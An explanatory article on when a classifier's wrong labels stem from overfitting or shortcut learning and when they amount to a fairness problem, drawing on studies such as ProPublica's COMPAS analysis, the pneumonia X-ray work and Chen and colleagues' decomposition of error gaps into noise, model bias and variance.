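# When a classifier's wrong labels come from overfitting and when they are a fairness problem

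## How a classifier comes to label someone wrongly

A classifier is a rule that sorts cases into categories. Banks use classifiers to separate loan applicants who will probably repay from those who probably won't, hospitals use them to flag X-rays that may show disease, and courts use them to rate the risk defendants pose. Most modern classifiers are built by machine learning, in which a program searches records of past cases for patterns that go along with an outcome. The classifier then applies those patterns to new people, and it always labels some of them wrongly.

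In an example adapted from Creel and Hellman's *The Algorithmic Leviathan* (2022), a woman with a degree from Williams College, a small college in Massachusetts, applies for a loan that she would repay. The lender's classifier rejects her because the few Williams graduates among the lender's past borrowers all happened to default. Her case raises the questions of what caused the error and who bears errors like it. An investigator could look for the cause in this one case by examining the lender's records and model. Finding out who bears such errors requires many cases, because a single rejection cannot show whether the lender's mistakes affect women more often than men, or one ethnic group more than another. Researchers disagree about which question a fairness analysis should ask first, and much of the disagreement depends on what a few technical terms mean.

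### Scores, thresholds and two kinds of error

A learning program is trained on past cases, called its training data. Each case pairs a description of a person (income, debts, college) with what that person went on to do. From these the program builds a score that estimates how likely the outcome is for someone with a given description. The classifier flags everyone whose score is above a threshold and passes everyone below it. *Classification*, a chapter of a textbook on fairness in machine learning, gives the rule for choosing the threshold. If a wrong flag and a missed case are equally bad, the best threshold on a perfectly estimated probability is one half, and if wrong flags are worse, it should be higher. Developers also set aside some past cases, the held-out data, to check the classifier on people who were not part of its training.

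A classifier can make two kinds of error. "Positive" means having the outcome the classifier is meant to detect, which is often bad for the person. The false positive rate is the share of people without the outcome whom the classifier wrongly flags, and the false negative rate is the share of people with the outcome whom it misses.

*How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, a 2016 study by the investigative newsroom ProPublica, compared the risk scores of defendants in Broward County, Florida, with their arrest records over the next two years. COMPAS, a commercial tool, scored each defendant from 1 to 10, and ProPublica counted anyone who scored above 4 as flagged.

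| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Not rearrested, not flagged | 990 | 1,139 |
| Not rearrested, flagged | 805 | 349 |
| Rearrested, not flagged | 532 | 461 |
| Rearrested, flagged | 1,369 | 505 |
| False positive rate | 805 of 1,795 (45%) | 349 of 1,488 (23%) |
| False negative rate | 532 of 1,901 (28%) | 461 of 966 (48%) |

By these counts, the tool labeled 64% of Black defendants and 67% of white defendants correctly, but its mistakes differed in direction. Black defendants who did not reoffend were wrongly flagged nearly twice as often as white defendants who did not. White defendants who were back in jail within two years had more often been labeled low risk than Black defendants who were. When ProPublica flagged only scores of 8 and above, the ratio of Black to white false positive rates rose from about two to about three.

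A disparity is a difference between groups in an error rate or in the rate of a decision. *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) defines two common criteria for ruling out disparities. Equalized odds requires the false positive rate and the false negative rate to be the same in every group. Demographic parity requires every group to receive the favourable decision at the same rate. The Broward County scores fail both criteria. They fail demographic parity because COMPAS flagged 59% of the Black defendants and 35% of the white ones.

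### A pattern that is an accident

The lender's rule came to include Williams College because the learning program adjusts the rule to reduce mistakes on the training data, and it has nothing beyond those data to separate real patterns from flukes. Suppose that one borrower in ten defaults and that the records contain three Williams graduates. The chance that all three default through bad luck is one in a thousand, so three defaults look like strong evidence against Williams. But the records also divide borrowers by employer, by postcode, and by every combination of these. Among 5,000 such sets of three people, about five will consist entirely of defaulters by chance. A flexible enough program will find those sets, because refusing their members lowers its error on the training data.

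Overfitting is learning patterns that hold in the training data by accident and fail on new cases. It produces one kind of spurious correlation, an association in the data that does not hold where the model is used. Bell and Wang (2024) explain in *The Pragmatic Frames of Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* that the problem is so general because infinitely many rules fit any fixed set of training data perfectly, and developers have only limited control over which one the program learns.

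Testing on held-out data catches overfitting because the chance pattern in the training data does not repeat in new data. Williams graduates outside the training data default at the ordinary rate of one in ten, so a rule that refuses them all makes mistakes it did not make in training, and the classifier's accuracy drops. But a college that supplied three borrowers to the training data may supply one to the held-out data, or none, so the test can show that the classifier overfits without showing that Williams graduates are among the people it wrongly refuses.

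*When is automated decision making legitimate?*, another chapter of the same textbook, lists the standard remedies for overfitting. Larger samples make coincidences rarer, a penalty on complicated models discourages rules based on very few cases, and separate test data gives a realistic measure of the overfitting that remains. According to the chapter, overfitting is generally not a serious problem with these remedies in place unless the sample is small. That exception can matter even in a large dataset, because a lender with a million records may still have only three from Williams.

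A classifier can label someone wrongly even when the patterns it has learned are real. For example, a careful loan applicant may resemble people who default. In the usual breakdown of error into noise, model bias and variance, this counts as noise.

### A pattern built into the data

In *Why Should I Trust You?*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) deliberately trained a bad classifier to distinguish photographs of wolves from photographs of huskies. They used 20 pictures, hand-picked so that every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. On 60 further pictures, the classifier predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom of the frame, whatever the animal looked like. They then showed ten of its predictions, eight of them correct, to 27 graduate students who had taken a course in machine learning. Ten of the students said they would trust the classifier, and three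 said so after seeing which parts of each image had determined the prediction.

The classifier would have relied on snow even more firmly if it had been trained on 20,000 pictures chosen in the same way, so the problem was not overfitting to a tiny training set. If the researchers had held back some of their hand-picked pictures as a test, the classifier could have scored perfectly, because those pictures would also have had snow behind every wolf. Snow is a shortcut, a spurious correlation present throughout a dataset, so testing on pictures from the same source does not reveal it.

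In a less contrived case from the same paper, the researchers trained a classifier to tell messages in an online discussion group about atheism from messages in one about Christianity. It scored 94.0% on held-out messages from the same collection but 57.3% on web pages about the two subjects, where random guessing would score 50%. It had relied on message headers and the names of frequent posters. The researchers then removed many of these clues and trained a second version, which scored lower on the held-out messages (88.6%) but higher on the web pages (69.0%). Choosing between the two by held-out score would have meant picking the one that did worse on the web pages.

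In a well-known example from medicine, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018, *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*) trained a neural network on chest X-rays from two American hospital systems, the National Institutes of Health (NIH) and Mount Sinai. They measured the chance that it would score a random patient with pneumonia higher than a random patient without, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The network got 0.931 on held-out X-rays from the same two systems and 0.815 on X-rays from a third, in Indiana. It could almost always tell which hospital an X-ray came from, and 34.2% of the Mount Sinai X-rays showed pneumonia, compared with 1.2% of the NIH ones. Ranking patients by hospital alone gave 0.861.

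The researchers then varied this clue. They drew training sets of 20,000 patients, half from each system, which differed only in how the pneumonia cases were divided between the two. When 5% of patients at each had pneumonia, the network scored 0.739 on held-out X-rays and 0.732 in Indiana. When 9.9% had it at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at the NIH, the network scored 0.899 on held-out X-rays and 0.641 in Indiana. Indiana had only 39 pneumonia cases, so its figures are rough, but it is clear enough that the held-out score rose while the Indiana score fell.

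The word PORTABLE is a similar but smaller clue. It is printed on some X-rays because a technician took them with a portable machine at the bedside of a patient too ill to get up (not in an ambulance, as Creel and Hellman retell the story). Zech's post about the work, *What are radiological deep learning models actually learning?*, has heatmaps of the image regions that pushed the network towards or away from a diagnosis. In one X-ray, the network gave positive weight to PORTABLE and counted the suspicious patch of lung as evidence against pneumonia. It still ranked the patient as more likely to have pneumonia than 88% of the others. The published study is more cautious, noting only that a network "could potentially" learn this clue. The NIH records do not mark which scans were portable, so Zech could not measure how far the network depended on it. Later researchers tested the influence of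 text on COVID-19 models more directly. According to Physics World's *Machine learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable*, they swapped the written text between positive and negative images and found that the models' performance depended on it.

### Why the held-out test catches one and misses the other

Developers usually make held-out data by splitting one dataset at random. A coincidence among the cases in one part is unlikely to recur in the other, but patterns introduced by the collection process, such as snow behind wolves or a hospital's own markers, appear in both.

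The textbook gives the example of a coach who picks runners by the colour of their shoes. If the slow runners at one trial happen to prefer red, a rule against red shoes will fail on the next group. But suppose the only shoe supplier makes small sizes in red and large sizes in blue, and runners with bigger feet are faster. Then the same rule will keep working on new groups of runners until another supplier opens.

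*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) defines overfitting features as those that work on the training data but fail on a test set from the same source, and shortcut features as those that work on both but fail on data that differ systematically. Zech and colleagues also describe their network's failure as distinct from overfitting, since all their results came from held-out X-rays. Creel and Hellman use "overfitting" for the college, wolf and scan examples alike. The narrower usage is more helpful for finding a remedy, because more data of the same kind will correct a false pattern about Williams College but won't stop a classifier from using snow to identify wolves.

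PORTABLE is a harder case than snow because doctors everywhere order bedside scans for their sickest patients. According to the post, the clue should work at other hospitals too, so even a test on another hospital's X-rays might not expose it. Relying on the clue harms exceptions, such as a patient with pneumonia who was well enough to walk to the X-ray room.

### Cause and distribution

This table sorts errors by their cause and by who bears them. The rows separate errors that change when developers retrain the model on another sample of the same kind from errors that persist. Developers can measure this with self-consistency, the probability that two models from the same training process give a person the same label. The columns separate errors that fall evenly across groups from errors concentrated in one.

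| | Spread evenly across groups | Concentrated in one group |
|---|---|---|
| Change with retraining | Three chance defaults lead a lender's model to refuse graduates of one small college. Another sample would have pointed to another college, and the people refused come from all groups alike. | A lender has few past borrowers from one immigrant community. Its estimates for them swing from sample to sample, and most of its mistakes land there. |
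| Stay fixed | A pneumonia model relies on the word PORTABLE and misses sick patients who walked to the X-ray room. Such patients come from all groups alike. | A hospital ranks patients by predicted cost, and Black patients cost less than equally sick patients of other races. Every retrained model ranks them too low. |

*When is automated decision making legitimate?* recounts how Obermeyer and colleagues found that a health system's algorithm underestimated how much Black patients would benefit from extra care. The algorithm predicted costs as a stand-in for medical need, so more cost data would not have corrected the error. Errors can also be built into a formula that involves no training. *Classification* notes that the body mass index, weight divided by the square of height, overstates risk for taller people.

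A single wrong refusal in the top right cell is an instance of both overfitting, which is a cause of wrong labels, and disparity, which is a matter of how they are distributed across groups. Hardt and colleagues call equalized odds and demographic parity "oblivious" because these criteria depend only on the labels, the true outcomes and the group memberships, not on how the classifier arrived at its labels. The criteria therefore can't show whether a gap comes from a shortage of data on one group or from a badly chosen target.

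Researchers also use the term "spurious" for both kinds of problem. Bell and Wang reviewed 287 machine-learning papers to see why researchers object to a correlation. The most common reason, found in 126 papers, was that the correlation fails on new data, but 80 papers included the objection that it does social or ethical harm. Some papers gave more than one reason.

The lender's model refused the Williams graduate because it overfit to three defaults that happened by chance. A model trained on a new sample would very probably approve her. Whether her refusal is also a fairness problem depends on whom else the model refuses by accident and which groups they belong to.

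## The case for looking for statistical causes first

Suppose the lender finds that it wrongly refuses members of one immigrant community twice as often as other applicants. Its developers could make the two rates match by giving the community its own threshold, as Hardt and colleagues proposed. But the gap may exist because the lender has too few past borrowers from the community, because its model is too simple to describe them, or because its application form leaves out whatever best predicts whether they repay. Adjusting the threshold fixes none of these problems, and developers who do it first may never learn which one they had.

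Chen, Johansson and Sontag (2018), in *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?*, argued that developers should break down a gap in error rates between groups into noise, model bias and variance before they impose a fairness constraint, which requires the gap to stay below some limit. Such constraints usually reduce accuracy, and extra errors in hospitals and courts hurt people. One standard method evens out error rates by changing some of the classifier's labels at random, which Chen and colleagues call unjustifiable for tasks such as scoring how ill a patient is. If the gap comes from too little data, a hospital can narrow it by collecting more, which also improves its predictions.

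Chen and colleagues leave historical bias in the labels out of their scope, so the argument depends on the recorded outcomes being correct. Their method would not have exposed the health system's use of cost as a stand-in for medical need, because a model can predict cost equally well for every group.

### Noise, model bias and variance at a point

The definitions apply to a point, meaning all the people with the same recorded description. The typical label at a point is the one most models would give if the developers retrained the model many times, each time on a fresh sample of the same size. The best label is the one that is wrong least often, given only the recorded variables.

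- Noise is the share of people at the point for whom even the best label is wrong.
- Model bias is 1 if the typical label differs from the best label, and 0 if they agree.
- Variance is the share of the retrained models that depart from the typical label.

At a point where every applicant would repay, the best label is "approve" and the noise is zero. If 30% of the retrained models refuse these applicants, the typical label is still "approve", so the model bias is 0 and the variance is 0.3. An applicant's chance of a wrong refusal is therefore 0.3.

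If 70% of the models refuse them, the typical label is "refuse" and the model bias is 1. The variance is still 0.3, but the models that depart from the typical label are now correct, so the chance of a wrong refusal is 1 − 0.3 = 0.7. So variance increases error where the typical label is right and reduces it where the typical label is wrong.

Noise is also weighted, by the share of models that give the best label minus the share that don't. Suppose one applicant in five at the first point would default. The noise is then 0.2, its weight is 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4, and the error is 0.4 × 0.2 + 0.3 = 0.38. Counting directly gives the same answer, since 70% of models approve and are wrong a fifth of the time, while 30% refuse and are wrong four-fifths of the time.

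Chen and colleagues prove that the same sum holds for whole groups. Write N, B and V for a group's average noise, model bias and variance, with the weights included:

error of a group = N + B + V

gap between groups 1 and 2 = |(N₁ − N₂) + (B₁ − B₂) + (V₁ − V₂)|

The result covers the overall error rate, the false positive rate and the false negative rate. It also covers squared error in numerical predictions, where every weight is 1.

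Because the gap between two groups' error rates is a sum, its parts can cancel. If one group has 0.05 more noise and the other has 0.05 more variance, the two error rates match. Auditors who compared only the rates would pass a model that has too few useful variables for one group and too few cases for the other.

### A remedy for each part

If the groups differ in noise, the remedy is to measure new variables, because neither a different model nor more cases can separate people whose recorded values are the same. If the groups differ in model bias, the remedy is a more flexible model. Chen and colleagues give the example of a linear model, which can follow a curved pattern only over a short stretch, so it may fit the group that lies on that stretch and misfit the other. If the groups differ in variance, the remedy is more data, especially from the group with fewer cases. The usual way to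 reduce variance without new data is regularisation, a penalty on complicated models, but it isn't guaranteed to shrink the gap.

Chen and colleagues also prove that if two groups differ in noise, developers without new information can close the gap only by adding model bias or variance beyond what the best possible classifier would have, which makes the predictions worse for someone. Most fairness constraints do this, and Chen and colleagues think it reasonable only when the model is already close to the best possible and nobody can measure anything more.

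The three parts are hard to separate in practice. Developers can estimate variance by resampling, but estimating noise and model bias is difficult when each person has many recorded variables. Comparing two models on the same data is easier because the noise is the same for both, so any difference in their gaps comes from model bias and variance.

### Learning curves by group

A learning curve shows how a model's error falls as the training data grow. In many kinds of model, the curve flattens towards a floor. The error that more data would remove is estimation error, and the floor consists of noise and any model bias that more data will not remove. Chen and colleagues use the curve's shape to predict how more data would affect each group's error.

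Suppose a group's error is 2/√n + floor, where n is the number of training cases from that group. The larger group has 10,000 cases and a floor of 0.10, so its error is 0.02 + 0.10 = 0.12. The table shows what happens as the lender collects more cases from the smaller group, first if its floor is also 0.10 and then if its floor is 0.15.

| Cases from the smaller group | Estimation error | Error if floor is 0.10 | Gap | Error if floor is 0.15 | Gap |
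|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.08 | 0.25 | 0.13 |
| 1,600 | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.03 | 0.20 | 0.08 |
| 10,000 | 0.02 | 0.12 | 0 | 0.17 | 0.05 |

With equal floors, the gap of 0.08 disappears once the samples are equal. With unequal floors, it shrinks from 0.13 to 0.05 and stays there however many more cases the lender collects from both groups. At 400 cases, an auditor with a single model would see a gap of 0.08 or 0.13 and could not tell from that number how much of it more data would remove.

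The floors also limit what a constraint can achieve. If the floors of 0.10 and 0.15 are both pure noise, the smaller group's error cannot go below 0.15, so the two groups can have equal error rates only at 0.15 or higher. Equalizing them therefore puts the larger group's error at least 0.05 above its floor without lowering the smaller group's. Than (2026) proves a general version of this in *No-Free-Fairness*, for any decision rule and any nonnegative loss.

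Than traces disparity to the same three sources: noise in the task, finite samples, and model types that cannot fit one group. The theorem about finite samples covers tasks where a perfect rule exists and the data are clean. Than overstates this theorem, which shows that the worst-case average ratio of one group's error to the other's is at least 1/4, where a ratio of 1 would be parity.

### Incomes, intensive care and book reviews

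Chen and colleagues tried their method on three prediction tasks. The first used 32,561 census records to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year, using variables such as education, age and marital status, but not sex. The model was a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees. A false negative is a person who earns more than $50,000 but whom the model predicts does not.

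| | Men | Women | Measured gap | Projected gap with unlimited data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False negative rate | 0.388 | 0.448 | 0.060 | about 0.04 |
| False positive rate | 0.111 | 0.033 | 0.078 | about 0.08 |

The false-negative gap fell by 40% as the training data grew from 1,000 to 10,000 cases. The measured rates in the table come from a model trained on about 26,000 cases, and the projection implies that unlimited data would remove roughly another third of the gap. Limited data therefore explains part of the false-negative gap but not the false-positive gap, which the projection leaves unchanged. The false-positive gap probably remains because about 30% of the men in the data earned over $50,000 but only about 10% of the women did, so a model with good probability estimates will predict, rightly or wrongly, that few women earn that much.

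These figures are rough. Given the margins of error, the gap between the two false negative rates could be anywhere from zero to about 0.13, but there is clearly a gap in false positive rates.

Chen and colleagues looked for groups where the gap was unusually large, to see where new variables might help. Among executives and managers, who made up 12% of the sample, the model missed 41.2% of the high-earning women and 15.7% of the high-earning men. In all other occupations, it missed 54.3% and 46.1%. They suggest that the recorded variables explain male managers' pay better than female managers', and that splitting "managerial" into finer categories could help.

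The second task was to predict which intensive-care patients would die in hospital, using doctors' and nurses' notes on 25,879 adults at a Boston hospital. Error rates differed among five ethnic groups. Group size did not explain the pattern, since white patients made up 71% of the total but did not have the lowest error. Hispanic and Black patients died at similar rates (10.3% and 10.9%), but the model's error rates for them were very different.

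More training data narrowed some of the gaps. But among cancer patients, error ranged from 0.12 for Hispanic patients to 0.30 for those recorded as "Other", and the learning curves suggested that more notes would not help. Chen and colleagues recommended collecting laboratory results and fuller medical histories for these patients.

The third task was to predict the star rating of a book review from its text. Only 18% of the 13,244 reviews were of books by women, and the model's squared error was 0.358 for those and 0.224 for books by men. Adding more reviews of both men's and women's books lowered both errors, but the gap remained. Chen and colleagues then kept the number of reviews of men's books at 1,939 and increased the number for women's books from a tenth of that to 1,939. The error on women's books fell well below the error on men's.

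This is the clearest case of a gap that came from too little data, though the errors still differed when the amounts of data were equal. The projected floors of 0.0011 and 0.0013 are less convincing, because they would mean that a program with enough reviews could predict the star rating almost perfectly. Chen and colleagues themselves show, on artificial data, how hard it is to estimate a floor by extending a curve.

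### How a constraint can make things worse

Fairness constraints are usually applied to the training data, which is a problem for a model that fits that data almost perfectly. In *Leveling Down in Computer Vision*, Zietlow, Lohaus and colleagues (2022) pointed out that large image classifiers make close to no errors on their training pictures, so every group has nearly the same error rate there and the constraint has almost nothing to correct. The groups' error rates differ only on new pictures. Zietlow and colleagues also broke this gap down into noise, model bias and variance, and concluded that for such models nearly all of it is a difference in variance.

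They then tested existing fairness methods on CelebA, a large collection of celebrity photographs, with men and women as the groups. The methods shrank the gaps in error rates, but they lowered accuracy for both groups, and by more for the group that had been better off. Philosophers and lawyers call it levelling down when a policy reaches equality by making the better-off worse off, but here the worse-off group lost accuracy too. Measures such as equalized odds allow this because they require only that error rates be equal across groups, and a classifier that labels photographs at random meets that requirement.

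Adding more varied training data worked better. Zietlow and colleagues used an image generator to blend existing faces into new ones, adding more for whichever group the model performed worst on. With four groups, defined by sex and by whether the person had the feature the model was trained to detect, accuracy for the worst-off group rose from 61.7% to 68.1%, while overall accuracy fell from 87.4% to 85.8%. In a smaller test with two groups, men and women, accuracy rose slightly for the worse-off group, but the gap in true positive rates widened from 23.2 to 25.0 points. A developer who judged models by that gap would have rejected the improvement. Zietlow and colleagues recommend judging a model by its error on the worst-off group and collecting more data for that group.

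Fairness constraints can also make labels less stable. Long, Hsu and colleagues (2023), in *Arbitrariness Lies Beyond the Fairness-Accuracy Frontier*, tested whether such constraints increase predictive multiplicity, in which equally accurate models disagree about particular people. They trained ten models on the same data, changing only the random seed (the number that sets the random choices in training), and then applied fairness methods to each.

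On data from Brazil's college entrance exam, the average gap in true and false positive rates fell from 0.28 to 0.04 while accuracy fell only from 67% to 66%, which is a success by the usual measures. But under two of the three methods, scores became steadier for about half of the students and much less steady for the other half. In one test of predicting students' performance, the label for about a fifth of them was close to a coin flip. Under the third method, the models agreed on about 90% of the people.

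Long and colleagues give a simple example of how a constraint can do this. A classifier with one threshold is most accurate when the threshold is 0, where the gap is 0.15. If the gap may not exceed 0.10, the threshold has to move, and in their example moving it up or down reduces accuracy by exactly the same amount. People with scores between the two new thresholds then get a label that depends on which one the developers pick, whereas before there was a single most accurate threshold.

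The instability here comes from the random seed, whereas Cooper and colleagues vary the training sample. Either way, the person gets an arbitrary label. Averaging the scores of many constrained models removed most of the instability. With 30 models on the exam data, scores were as stable as before the constraint, and the gap stayed small.

Krco, Laugel and colleagues (2023), in *When mitigating bias is unfair*, applied several bias mitigation methods to the same model, tuned them to similar accuracy and fairness, and compared whose labels changed. On each of five datasets, fewer than 9% of the people affected by at least one method were affected by all of them. Repeating a single method could also change different people's labels. On the census income data, one method changed 18.9% of labels in an average run, but only 0.06% of people had their labels changed in all ten runs. On the COMPAS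 data, the same method changed 31.1% of labels in an average run and 29.7% in all ten, so the instability depends on the data as well as the method.

### Where constraints work

Constraints have a better record on tabular data about people, the kind that lenders and courts use. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Discrimination* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2023) divides disparity into two parts. Aleatoric discrimination is inherent in the data and would remain even with unlimited cases and the best possible model. Epistemic discrimination comes from developers' choices and from not knowing the best fair model. To separate them, the paper estimates the highest accuracy any classifier could reach while keeping disparity below a given limit, then measures how far existing methods fall short of it.

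On standard datasets, including the census income data and COMPAS, the best methods came close to the limit. Wang and colleagues concluded that these methods remove epistemic discrimination effectively and that testing new ones on the same data would gain little. This weakens the complaint that fairness constraints waste accuracy, because on these datasets any equally fair classifier would have to give up most of the accuracy that a good method gives up.

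However, Wang and colleagues' experiment removed by design the estimation error that worries Chen and Zietlow, because they trained on the whole dataset and drew their test cases from the same records. Their result applies to a developer with plenty of data, and Chen and colleagues already accept a constraint when the model is near its best and no more variables are available.

Wang and colleagues also take a view close to Chen's about missing information. They erased 70% of the recorded facts about one group (women in the income data, Black defendants in COMPAS) and 10% of those about the other group. The best achievable accuracy fell, and the constrained models got worse with it. They say the remedy is to collect better data.

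*Software Fairness Dilemma* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025, a different team from the 2018 one) suggests that levelling down is less common on such data than on images. The team ran eight fairness methods on 44 tasks, and usually the disadvantaged group gained and the privileged group lost. Depending on the method, the disadvantaged group's rate of favourable decisions rose by a large amount in 37.5% to 84.4% of tasks, and the privileged group's rate fell by a large amount in 31.3% to 62.5%. When the team applied the best method to the disadvantaged group only, that group kept its gains, the privileged group lost nothing, and the overall rate rose by about 0.01.

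Levelling down can still happen. In *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?* (2025), threshold adjustment lowered accuracy by 13.3 points for both the whole population and the worst-off group. The paper's explanation applies to equalized odds in general. Every group must have the same pair of error rates, so the constraint only allows pairs that are possible for the group the model predicts worst.

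Narla (2026), in *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm*, tested when adjusted thresholds help, using eight evaluations that included criminal justice, lending and health care. The study measured the largest gap between groups in the rate of positive predictions. Adjusting the thresholds reduced this gap in 9 of the 14 cases where it started above 0.2, but widened it in 3 of the 4 where it started below 0.05.

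Most of the failures in the first set came from tiny groups, such as the seven Asian defendants in the COMPAS test data. The remaining failure was the problem that Zietlow and colleagues described in computer vision, but it occurred in a random forest predicting students' grades. The forest had fitted its training data perfectly, and thresholds chosen on those data raised the difference from 0.235 to 0.363. When Narla chose the thresholds on held-out data, the difference fell to 0.007.

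Narla's lending results show why equal flagging rates need further checking. One model flagged the poorest quarter of borrowers as likely defaulters 2.8 times as often as the richest quarter. After the fairness adjustment, it flagged about 40% of each quarter of borrowers, although only 20% of all borrowers defaulted. Narla notes that the fairness constraint does not account for all of this increase in flagging, because the method is also designed to balance the two kinds of error.

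### Which data to collect

More data reduces variance, and recent work shows that the choice of data matters a good deal. *The Statistical Fairness-Accuracy Frontier* (Fallah, Jordan and Ulichney, 2025) studies a lender that must use one model for two groups. In the table above, each group's error depends only on its own cases, but in a shared model each group's data also affects the other's error. Estimation error can then raise one group's error while lowering the other's.

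The best way to divide a sampling budget therefore depends on how alike the groups are. If similar characteristics predict default in both, the lender should sample more cases from the group it gives more weight to and whose characteristics vary more. If the groups differ a lot and the lender cannot learn about its applicants' characteristics from another source, it should collect about the same number of cases from each.

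Even then, the extra cases may not help much. *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?* (2025) cites several studies in which raising a group's share of the training data barely changed the model's performance on that group.

The most direct test of the 2018 advice is *Investigating Data Interventions for Subgroup Fairness* (Tan, Shen and Chen, 2026), which also uses intensive care data and shares an author with the 2018 paper, its first author, Irene Chen. The 2018 projections assume that new cases come from the same source as the old ones. Hospitals have usually already used all of those cases, so in practice more data means another hospital's data, with different patients and record-keeping. For each of 12 American hospitals, Tan and colleagues trained a model on 1,000 patients, then added 1,000 from one of the other hospitals.

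At one hospital, every addition of extra patients improved accuracy overall and for white and Black patients, but nearly every addition reduced it for patients of other ethnicities. Some groups lost accuracy even when the extra patients came from the same hospital. Tan and colleagues tried three ways of choosing a source: the one with the highest share of the group, the one with the most patients from the group, and the one whose patients were most similar. None reliably predicted which additions would help.

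A better guide was whether the model predicted the outcome about as often as it occurred in the group, since accuracy was higher where the two rates were close. Adding data worked best when combined with calibration, which adjusts predicted risks after training so that, for example, about 20% of patients given a 20% risk have the outcome.

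## The case for treating wrong labels as a fairness problem

New data, better variables and a more flexible model all take time, and the lender keeps deciding on loans in the meantime. People who put fairness first start from the position of a member of the immigrant community who would have repaid but was refused. She has no loan, whether the refusal came from a small sample or from a loan officer's dislike of her.

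### A heavier burden, whatever the cause

Suppose a benefits agency falsely accuses 4% of honest claimants from one group and 2% from another. Honest members of the first group run twice the risk of losing their payments. That is true whether officials are prejudiced or the agency has too few records of the group. The fairness claim concerns who bears the harm, so evidence about the cause can't refute it. Ganesh, Daldaban and colleagues (2024), in *The Cost of Arbitrariness for Individuals*, point out that Canada's Supreme Court defines discrimination by its burdens on a group, "whether intentional or not".

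A shortage of records often results from past decisions too. The lender learns whether people repay only if it lends to them, so if its officers turned the community away for years, those refusals caused the shortage. According to Ganesh and colleagues, the choices that shape a model include what data to gather, how to filter them and which variables to keep, and developers don't always make these choices deliberately.

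Since 2009, prisons in Catalonia have used RisCanvi, a statistical tool that rates the risk that a prisoner will reoffend. An outside audit found that its false positive rate differed significantly between nationals and foreigners. To determine who reoffended, staff must apply complicated legal rules case by case, and they do so irregularly because they lack resources. For *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment*, Singh and Castillo (2026) wrote a program that applies these rules and used it to label more than 17,500 releases, 17 times as many as RisCanvi was trained on. The prison files already existed, but the labelling had not been done.

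Among people released in 2019, the largest difference in false positive rate between any two groups was 7.5 points with RisCanvi and 0.5 points with Singh and Castillo's recommended method. But the overall false positive rate rose from 5.2% to 27.8%, because RisCanvi flags few people and misses 84% of those who reoffend. These figures imply that every group's false positive rate would at least double, so the change would be an improvement for someone who objects to the difference between groups but not for someone who objects to false accusations themselves.

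The best reply to the argument about burdens is that the cause still determines which remedy works. *On the Cause of Unfairness* (2023) quotes a list of possible causes from Meta that also includes errors in the recorded variables, so guessing the cause is risky. A popular guess is that there are too few records of the disadvantaged group. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) tested this by removing more and more of that group from the training data until none was left. The gap between the groups' true positive rates hardly changed, and in two cases it shrank slightly, though chest X-rays were a partial exception. If a shortage of records isn't the cause, an agency could pay for more of them without narrowing the gap.

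The reply is right about repairs, but it leaves the group's complaint unaddressed while the search for the cause continues. An agency can stop accusing people based on a label alone even if it doesn't know why the label is wrong.

### Labels that are less stable for some groups

Estimation error rarely falls evenly, so calling an error an accident can wrongly suggest that it was equally likely to happen to anyone. *Observational Multiplicity* (George, Needell and Ustun, 2025) gives a simple case with two groups, where data on one group doesn't help the model make estimates for the other. If a group has n people in the training data, each with probability p of the outcome, the variance of the model's estimate for that group is about p(1 − p)/n.

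Suppose 10% of people default in both groups, and the lender has 10,000 past borrowers from one and 400 from the other. The estimated default rate will typically be off by 0.3 percentage points for the larger group and 1.5 for the smaller one. If the lender refuses everyone whose estimated risk is above 11%, it will almost never refuse the larger group by accident, but it will refuse everyone in the smaller group in about one sample out of four.

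Most real models share information between groups, which reduces this effect but doesn't eliminate it. According to Fallah and colleagues, a lucky sample may leave one group better off than the best shared model would, but it can't do this for both groups. They also say that the other group loses more than the lucky group gains when the two are weighted as the lender weights them.

Ganesh and colleagues measured how unequal the instability is by training many nearly identical models and comparing their labels.

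- **Faces.** They trained 50 models, which differed only in the random seed, to predict perceived gender from a collection of over 20,000 photographs. The share of people with low self-consistency was twice as large in the Asian group as in any other racial group. Adjusting the threshold to even out accuracy made labels less stable in every group.
- **Toxic comments.** They used 25 language models, again differing only in the seed, to classify Wikipedia comments as toxic or not. The models disagreed about roughly 30% of comments that mentioned Christianity and 68% of those that mentioned Muslims.
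- **Credit.** They trained 1,000 models on German credit records and kept 121 with similar accuracy. Only 6 also had similar accuracy across age groups, and those 6 disagreed about more people than the 121 did. Ganesh and colleagues did not compare stability between the age groups, so the test shows only that a fairness requirement can add instability.
- **Job applications.** In a survey of software developers, with 2,779 applications to Canadian companies, labels were less stable for women.

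The 68% sounds worse than it is, because a comment counts towards it if even one of the 25 models labels it differently from the rest. It is therefore a poor guide to how often two models would disagree. The comparison between the two religions still holds, because the same 25 models labelled both sets of comments.

The Catalan prison data support the opposite conclusion. Singh and Castillo collected 78 models with similar accuracy and similar error rates across groups. Two models picked at random gave a person the same label 91% of the time, and agreement was high within subgroups too. Nearly 70% of people got the same label from all 78 models. The models disagreed about the remaining 30% or so, the same share as for the comments on Christianity.

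If 78 models are each wrong about 35% of people, and their errors are spread over different people as evenly as possible, two of them will agree only about 54% of the time. The Catalan models agreed much more often because they mostly made the same mistakes. Singh and Castillo required that a worse record never lower someone's risk score and that error rates be similar across groups, and they suggest that these requirements left the models less room to differ. Ganesh and colleagues found the reverse in the credit data. All 78 models learned from the same records, so their agreement doesn't show that a person's label would stay the same if the models were trained on a new sample.

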